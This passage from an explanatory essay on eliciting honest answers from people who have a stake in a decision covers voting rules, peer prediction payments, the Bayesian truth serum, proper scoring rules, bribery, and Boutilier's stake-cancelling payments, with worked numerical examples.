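The most important difference is what respondents want. Riley's respondents want the decision to match their own opinion even if everyone else disagrees. Schoenebeck and Tao's contingent voters want the right decision, and would change their minds if they saw everyone's evidence. Suppose the contingent voters, who make up 60% of the large panel, wanted what Riley's respondents want. The impressed ones would tick "definitely accept" and the rest would tick "definitely reject". A good proposal would then have 44% of the panel definitely for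 it and 56% definitely against, and would fail. The rule would again be the same as majority rule, as one would expect from Riley's theorem.

Schoenebeck and Tao also assume that respondents share knowledge about the evidence and the mix of voters, which Riley does not assume.

Riley requires honesty to be a best choice, while Schoenebeck and Tao allow small gains from lying that vanish as the group grows. Their standard is stricter in that it also covers people who lie together, but it assumes that everyone else is honest and shares the same view of the panel.

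Camara and colleagues chose not to build on Schoenebeck and Tao's rule, mainly because it relies on particular assumptions about people's information, but also because it has more than one equilibrium. For example, if all 105 panellists tick "definitely accept", no single person can change the result. The contingent voters would have to switch to honest answers together, and strangers may be unable to arrange that.

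A more recent result also supports plain voting when the organiser knows little. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, consider a planner who has a good idea of what citizens want but no idea what they believe about one another, and who judges each voting rule by how well it does under the least favourable beliefs. With two options and a technical condition on preferences, the best rule ignores these beliefs and just counts votes, possibly with a threshold other than half. Asking about beliefs could help only if people with different beliefs were tempted to tell different lies, because the planner could then tailor the rule to each group. Zhang and Zhou's planner wants to satisfy preferences, not find out a fact, so the result doesn't apply directly to the panel. But like Riley's, it suggests that predictions are worth using only if the organiser knows something about how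 people form them.

Which model fits better depends on the survey. Members of a hiring committee who respect one another's judgment may well be contingent voters, and they know roughly who is committed. Staff voting on their own office probably aren't contingent voters, and many of them would tick "definitely" without thinking much about it.

### Tests and later work

No published study seems to have tested either rule with people who care about the result. The experiments on the surprisingly popular rule show that people can make useful predictions when they have nothing at stake. They don't show whether committed voters would admit to being committed, or whether contingent voters would remember to allow for the committed ones.

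Schoenebeck and Tao suggest a cheap field test. Groups would choose between two films that only some members have seen, using either the pair's rule or a majority vote, and would say afterwards how much they enjoyed the film. Riley listed experiments on the accuracy of his rules as future work in 2015 and again in *Essays in Information Elicitation and Market Design* (2016). A laboratory test could pay some participants for one outcome regardless of the facts, pay the others for a correct decision, and vary whether participants know how many are in each group. The theory predicts that the questionnaire will work much better when they know these numbers.

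Later theoretical work has mostly changed the assumptions about voters or the voting procedure. Deng and colleagues' rule for voters with opposed interests, discussed earlier, is one example. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025) also considers a majority and a minority who want opposite things once they know the facts, but it limits how many people can change their votes together, which is more realistic for a survey than unlimited coordination. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) keeps ordinary votes but adds a second round, and argues that this is more powerful than voting once.

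*Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026) considers many proposals instead of one, with residents voting on which public projects to fund from a fixed budget. It finds that having several projects and a budget limit creates barriers to pooling people's information that don't exist in a choice between two options. Schoenebeck and Tao had expected difficulty with more than two options, because there is no obvious median to use and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

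## Paying respondents to outweigh their stake in the decision

An organiser can also try to make honesty pay better than lying. An honest answer has to earn more than a false one by at least the commuter's $1,000 stake multiplied by the chance of being pivotal. With 101 staff, that is about $80 in an evenly divided office and $10 in one that leans 60–40. (A commuter who would give up $20 to avoid lying needs only $60 in the first office and nothing in the second.)

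The employer can't tell which staff are tempted to lie, so it has to offer everyone the same terms, including those who would have answered honestly without payment. It also needs something to check the answers against.

### Paying for agreement

Even if nobody ever establishes whether the building was safe, the employer can compare the answers with one another. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, in which the organiser pays each respondent according to how their answer compares with someone else's. A flat reward for agreement would push everyone towards the more popular answer, so the organiser pays more for agreeing on the less popular one.

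*Incentives for Expressing Opinions in Online Polls* (Jurca and Faltings, 2008) gives an example about a recession that also fits the office. Staff are unsure what share of their colleagues think the building is unsafe, and their beliefs about that share follow a Beta(6, 3) distribution. The expected share under Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b), which here is two-thirds. Each person also counts their own opinion as one more observation, which adds 1 to a if they think the building is unsafe and 1 to b if they think it is safe. So staff who think it is unsafe expect 70% of the others to agree with them, and staff who think it is safe expect 60% of the others to disagree.

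Multiplying the payments in the example by 200 gives these amounts:

| | Colleague says yes | Colleague says no |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent says yes | $140 | $0 |
| Respondent says no | $0 | $260 |

If the colleague is honest, someone who thinks the building is safe expects 0.4 × $260 = $104 from an honest no and 0.6 × $140 = $84 from a false yes. Someone who thinks it is unsafe expects $98 from an honest yes and $78 from a false no. In both cases, the honest answer pays $20 more. This just exceeds the $19 that a false yes is worth to the commuter for its effect on the decision, given that the commuter, with these beliefs, should put the chance of a 50–50 split among the others at 1.9%.

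The employer pays about $100 per person, or $10,000 in all, to outweigh a $19 incentive to lie. The payments are this large because the two groups' expectations differ by only ten percentage points, which makes a colleague's answer weak evidence about whether the respondent lied. With the same beliefs, an $80 margin would cost about $40,000 and a $10 margin about $5,000. If staff knew that each colleague says yes with probability 0.5, no payment of this kind would work, however large. A person's own opinion would then give them no information about anyone else's, so both groups would earn more from the same answer.

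The usual theory leaves out respondents' stake in the decision. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 reward schemes and describes the standard assumption that respondents care about their reward and not about what the organiser does with the information. Jurca and Faltings mention that people answering a poll on interest rates may want a certain policy adopted, and that incentives would have to overcome that motive too, but their model doesn't include it.

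Adding the stake afterwards, as above, keeps one commuter honest if the colleagues are honest, but it fails in an office full of commuters. If all 101 say yes, the building closes and each of them collects $140 instead of about $100, so the added payment rewards them for lying together.

### When the organiser doesn't know what respondents expect

The employer could choose $140 and $260 only because it knew what staff expected of one another. If each of the two expectations might be off by two percentage points, the employer has to raise the payments by roughly 60% to keep the margin. If it has no idea what staff expect, no set of payments is safe.

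*Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) proves this for any scheme that pays according to the answers alone. The proof compares an office whose staff start from a Beta(2, 3) prior, and so expect 40% of their colleagues to say yes, with one whose staff start from Beta(3, 2) and expect 60%.

1. Someone in the first office who thinks the answer is yes moves to Beta(3, 3).
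2. Someone in the second office who thinks the answer is no also moves to Beta(3, 3).
3. These two people hold opposite opinions but have identical expectations about their colleagues, so any table of payments offers them the same expected reward for a yes and the same for a no.
4. If yes pays more, the second person should lie. If no pays more, the first should.

With the payments above, both would expect $70 for a yes and $130 for a no, so both would say no. An employer who knew which office it was dealing with could easily fix this. In the first office, for example, it could make honesty best for everyone by paying $150 for agreeing on yes and $100 for agreeing on no. In the second, it would have to pay more for agreeing on no.

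A flat fee is a trivial exception to the theorem because it pays the same for honest answers and lies. But if a respondent has even a dollar at stake in the decision, equal pay isn't enough to ensure an honest answer.

Prelec's truth serum, whose scores can serve as payments, avoids the problem by also asking respondents how they expect others to answer. On a very large example panel, if everyone else is honest, an impressed panellist averages 0.17 points for an honest yes and −0.12 for a false no. An unimpressed one averages 0.02 for an honest no and −0.33 for a false yes. Honesty therefore earns at least about 0.3 points more than lying on average, so the organiser has to pay about $67 a point to outweigh a $20 gain from lying.

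The scores add up to zero across the panel, so some honest people lose money. An impressed panellist who says yes to a bad proposal loses about one point, or $67. Jurca and Faltings object that nobody will pay to take part in an opinion poll. A flat fee of $67 would cover the loss and be the organiser's entire cost per person. A table of matching payments with the same $20 margin would cost about $75 per panellist, and its designer would have to know that the two groups expect 34% and 22% support.

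### False answers that help

Jurca and Faltings also designed a scheme that needs neither the organiser's knowledge nor a second question, but it allows some false answers. The organiser publishes the running share of yes answers, R, and pays respondents whose answer matches a later one. A match on yes pays c × (1 − R) and a match on no pays c × R, where c is a constant, so a match on the answer that is rarer so far pays more.

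Suppose the published figure starts at a nominal 5 yes answers out of 10. The staff expect either 60% or 70%, depending on their own opinion, so they all think 50% is too low. In equilibrium the first three respondents say yes whatever they believe, which brings the figure to 8 out of 13, or 62%. This is between the two expectations, so the next respondent answers honestly. Later respondents learn something about the true share from honest answers, and whenever the published figure drifts outside the range of expectations, another run of false answers brings it back. Jurca and Faltings show that the figure converges to the true share. Their later paper calls this *helpful reporting* and extends it to questions with any number of possible answers.

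A helpful liar moves the published result towards what they believe is the true share, and stops lying once the figure looks right. The commuter wants the building closed, so they have no reason to stop lying before a majority for closing it is safe. If the published figure is 80%, a helpful respondent who expects 60% says no, but the commuter still says yes.

The scheme also becomes a weaker defence against stakes as the poll goes on. Take a respondent who thinks the building is safe and expects a share q of yes answers. When R lies between the two groups' expectations, the margin for honesty is

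(1 − q) × c × R − q × c × (1 − R) = c × (R − q).

When the published figure is 65%, someone who expects 60% has a margin of 5% of c. If c is $400, the margin is $20 and the payments are $140 and $260, as before. But as respondents learn the true share, the two groups' expectations converge. After 91 honest answers they are only about one percentage point apart, so at least one group is within half a point of the published figure, and c would have to be about $4,000 to keep a $20 margin for everyone. Jurca and Faltings suggest reducing the rewards over time, because each new opinion adds less information. That is sensible when respondents care only about payment, but when they also have a stake in the decision, the rewards have to increase over time.

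### Payments against a reason to lie

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested truth serum payments against a competing reward. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which were made up. Some participants learned that the third with the highest truth serum scores would get $25 each. For the rest, a random third would get the $25. As the competing reward, some participants in each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

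The ten cents alone led people to claim more items, both real and made-up. Participants who received truth serum payments claimed about as many real items as the control group and fewer made-up ones, even when they also earned ten cents an item. They also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire.

This is encouraging, although the temptation was small. Claiming all 24 made-up items would have earned $2.40, against a chance of winning $25. Weaver and Prelec had also told participants that honest answers would score higher on average, and that an MIT professor had published the method in *Science*. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method* and argues that most experiments on truth serum test the effect of the announcement, not the formula. The announcement works fairly well. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it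 was hypothetical. When the researchers described truth serum scoring to a group voting hypothetically, 66% voted for the donation.

In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants saw their scores after each question without any explanation, and claimed to recognize fewer made-up items as they went along. But when Gao and colleagues explained the payments and let people play a simple peer prediction game repeatedly, participants soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, and were less truthful than a control group paid a flat fee. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend these schemes yet, mainly because respondents can't follow most of them.

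Neither the ten-cent payments nor the coordination game involved a collective decision. In a survey with stakes, respondents who want the same action already have a reason to coordinate, so Gao's result is the more worrying one.

### When the outcome becomes known

Prizes can be much smaller when answers are checked against the facts instead of against colleagues' answers. Suppose engineers will inspect the building next year whatever the staff decide, and the employer pays a prize to everyone whose answer is right. An employee who is 90% sure that the building is safe has a 90% chance of winning with an honest no and a 10% chance with a false yes, so honesty is worth 80% of the prize. The prize must therefore exceed $100 to outweigh the $80 temptation, or $12.50 to outweigh the $10 temptation. For an employee who is only 60% sure, honesty is worth 20% of the prize, so these amounts rise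 to $400 and $50, and no prize is large enough for someone who is exactly undecided.

Lehmann notes that the incentive survives if the organiser inspects only occasionally, so for people who don't mind the risk, a one-in-ten chance of inspection with a tenfold prize works as well as a certain inspection with the original prize. But the inspection must be possible whichever action the employer takes. If closing the building means demolishing it before the inspection, a lie that gets it closed can't be detected.

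A *scoring rule* extends this to stated probabilities. It pays according to the stated probability and what later happens, and it is *strictly proper* if only a respondent's true belief maximises their expected payment. The quadratic rule pays

β × (1 − (o − r)²),

where r is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the most the organiser can have to pay. If the respondent's true belief is q, stating r instead lowers the expected payment by β × (r − q)².

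Now suppose the organiser acts on the report by spending an amount that rises with r at a rate ℓ, and the respondent gains c for each dollar spent. Overstating the probability brings in c × ℓ × (r − q), so the net gain from lying is

c × ℓ × (r − q) − β × (r − q)².

This is highest when

r − q = cℓ / (2β).

The gain from a very small lie is proportional to its size, while the cost is proportional to the square of its size, so a small enough lie is always profitable. A larger budget makes the most profitable lie smaller but never reduces it to zero.

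For example, a surveyor states the probability of a severe storm within five years, and an employer will spend $1 million times that probability on its roof. The surveyor will earn one cent for each dollar spent.

| Budget β | Overstatement | Extra spending | Surveyor's net gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10 points | $100,000 | $500 |
| $500,000 | 1 point | $10,000 | $50 |
| $5 million | 0.1 points | $1,000 | $5 |

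In the last column, a surveyor who would give up $50 to avoid lying is honest with a budget of $500,000, but that is still half of the most the employer could spend on the roof.

If the employer splits the job among n surveyors, uses their average report and divides the budget equally, each surveyor has 1/n of the influence and 1/n of the payment. A surveyor with a stake therefore still overstates by cℓ / (2β). If only one of them has a stake, the average moves by 1/n of that amount. If they all have the same stake, splitting the job doesn't help, because the average moves as far as it did with one surveyor.

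### The least distortion a budget can buy

A cleverer payment might do better than the quadratic rule. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that it can't do better without limit. They allow any strictly proper payment, and also let the organiser act on the reports in a different way from the one it would use if it knew the beliefs. For small stakes, there are always some beliefs for which the action misses its target by at least about

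(1/16) × (γ / β) × sensitivity,

where γ is the sum of all respondents' stakes per unit of the action, ignoring their direction.

*Sensitivity* measures how strongly the intended action depends on beliefs. To calculate it, take k respondents, change their beliefs one at a time by at most δ each, and add up how far the intended action moves at each step. Square the total and divide it by δ × k × log(3k). The sensitivity is the largest value this can take. It is zero only if the action ignores beliefs, and for an average of n reports it grows roughly with ℓ² / n. In the roof example with a budget of $50,000, the full formula implies that no scheme can guarantee an error below about $10,000. That leaves some room to improve on the quadratic rule, whose error is $100,000, but not to solve the problem.

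Wüthrich and colleagues' *adaptive payments* concentrate the incentive where a report makes a difference. Suppose the employer spends nothing if the stated probability is below 40%, the full million if it is above 60%, and an amount in between otherwise. A surveyor who says 15% instead of 10% does no harm, so there is little point in paying to prevent it. Between 40% and 60%, the penalty for a given lie grows three times as fast as it would if the same incentive were spread evenly. Outside that range, it grows half as fast. For a family of rules built from straight lines, they prove that the distortion matches the lower bound, apart from a constant and a factor that grows slowly with the number of respondents. The organiser doesn't need to know anyone's stake or what evidence they have.

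### A hard cut-off

Adaptive payments work only if the action changes gradually, and a yes/no decision changes abruptly. Wüthrich and colleagues show that if the action jumps by d at some cut-off, the distortion can be at least d/16, however small the stakes and however large the budget. When the decision is whether to close, the probability of closure will be wrong by at least one-sixteenth with some beliefs.

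Under the quadratic rule, a larger budget narrows the range of beliefs at which lying is profitable but can't eliminate it. Suppose the employer closes the building if a single surveyor puts the chance of danger above 50%, and the surveyor gains $1,000 from closure. A surveyor who believes the chance is 49% has to overstate it by just over one percentage point. With a budget of $100,000, that lie costs the surveyor about $10 and brings in $1,000. For a budget of β dollars, lying is profitable for beliefs up to √(1,000 / β) below the cut-off, which is ten percentage points for a budget of $100,000 and one point for $10 million.

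Using 101 surveyors and a majority vote doesn't save money if each has the same stake. Each surveyor has about a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote, so lying gains them only $10 on average. A budget of $1,000 each then leaves the same band of ten points, but the total is again about $100,000.

The damage may still be modest. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, points out that a decision maker who has chosen the cut-off well is indifferent between the two actions there, so lies that change the action only near the cut-off do little harm. The theorem makes no distinction between small and large losses. If being right about closure is worth V to the employer and being wrong is worth nothing, the employer loses 2% of V in expectation when a surveyor turns a belief of 49% into a closure. The expected loss rises to 20% of V for a belief of 40%, at the far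 edge of the ten-point band.

An organiser can also remove the jump by deciding partly by lottery, with the probability of closure rising steadily from 0 to 1 as the stated probability goes from 40% to 60%. With the $100,000 budget, a surveyor who believes the probability is 50% then overstates it by 2.5 points, which raises the chance of closure by 12.5 points. Doubling the budget halves both figures. The drawback is that the employer sometimes closes a building that is probably safe.

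### Bribes

Sometimes a respondent's stake in the decision is a bribe paid by a third party. This changes the result, because the organiser can make bribery unprofitable without making it impossible.

Wüthrich and colleagues give the example of a city that will spend between $30 million and $130 million on flood barriers, depending on its experts' average reported probability of a flood. A construction company earns 5% of whatever the city spends and can offer the experts a share of the total. Even a small share is expensive, because the company pays it on the tens of millions that the city would have spent anyway but gains only from the extra spending. If the experts' reports are hard enough to influence, the company does best by offering no bribe, and everyone is honest.

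By their formula, a total budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is sufficient. The resulting $100 million is unreasonable for one expert, but the budget falls to $5 million for 20 experts and $1 million for 100. The proof allows for much more money than is needed. Repeating the calculation with the quadratic rule gives about $8.3 million divided by the number of experts, or roughly $420,000 for 20.

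But the guarantee depends heavily on the form of the bribe. A company that offered experts a share only of spending above the guaranteed $30 million would give them the same reason to exaggerate at a much lower cost. When the experts think a flood is very unlikely, the company would pay almost nothing for spending that would have happened anyway, and no fixed budget would deter the company for every belief the experts might hold.

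The researchers also simulated a lender, using data from a study in Uganda in which they lent about $80 each to 79 farmers in four villages and asked other villagers how likely each farmer was to repay. Borrowers repaid 85% of the loans in full. The simulated lender uses the villagers' reports to set the size of each loan, earns 20% if the loan is repaid, and loses the whole amount otherwise. It also pays respondents enough to deter lying by a friend of the borrower who would gain 10% of the loan.

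| Policy, for a maximum loan of $80 | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|
| Lend $80 to everyone, ask nobody | $1.60 |
| Ask 10 people about each borrower | $1.49 |
| Ask 500 people | $3.00 |
| Ask 1,000 people | $3.20 |

(Making the loan size less responsive to the reports lets the lender beat the first policy with ten people too.)

The field study did not use adaptive payments. The simulation assumes that people answer honestly once the budget is large enough, so it estimates what honest reports would be worth to the lender after paying for them. With 500 people per borrower in the simulation, the budget that the theory requires is less than a dollar, shared among all 500. That may be enough to deter a rational briber, but it seems too little to make anyone spend a minute thinking about the borrower. Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge this problem and hope that asking around ten people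 per borrower would be a workable compromise.

### Cancelling a known stake

If the organiser knows exactly what a respondent stands to gain, it can cancel the stake instead of outweighing it. Boutilier proposes paying a proper score minus the respondent's benefit from the action taken. In the commuter's case, the employer deducts $1,000 from the payment if the building closes. This cancels the $1,000 the commuter gains from the shorter journey, so the commuter does best by maximising the expected score, which means answering honestly. Boutilier proves that when the stake is known, every payment that makes honesty best has this form.

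This works whether the cut-off is hard or gradual. It also works when commuters lie together, because they gain no more from closure than one who lies alone. Since the deduction depends only on the action, the employer could use it even if nobody ever learns whether the building was safe. The commuter would then be indifferent about closure, so a slight dislike of lying would be enough to make them answer honestly.

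Few commuters would agree to pay $1,000 when the building closes, so the employer would probably have to replace the deduction with a $1,000 bonus when it stays open. For 101 commuters that could cost $101,000, about ten times as much as the matching payments, because the bonus covers the whole stake rather than the stake multiplied by the chance of being pivotal. The employer would save that money by closing the building, so staff might want it to commit in advance to following the vote. Boutilier notes that a company could instead require forecasts from its employees, or consult people who need little compensation because their interests are already close to its own.

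Small errors in the estimated stake do limited harm. If the commuter really gains $1,100 and the employer deducts $1,000, a stake of $100 remains. With a quadratic score and a budget of $10,000, a single respondent would then lie only if their belief was within ten points of the cut-off, compared with 33 points without the deduction.

Finding out each person's stake is harder. An employer can look up how far people live from each site, but not how much they mind the journey. If it asks them and bases a bonus on the answer, every commuter has a reason to exaggerate. Boutilier mentions preliminary work with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a decision maker who always takes the best action can't, in general, get people to reveal both their forecast and their stake truthfully.
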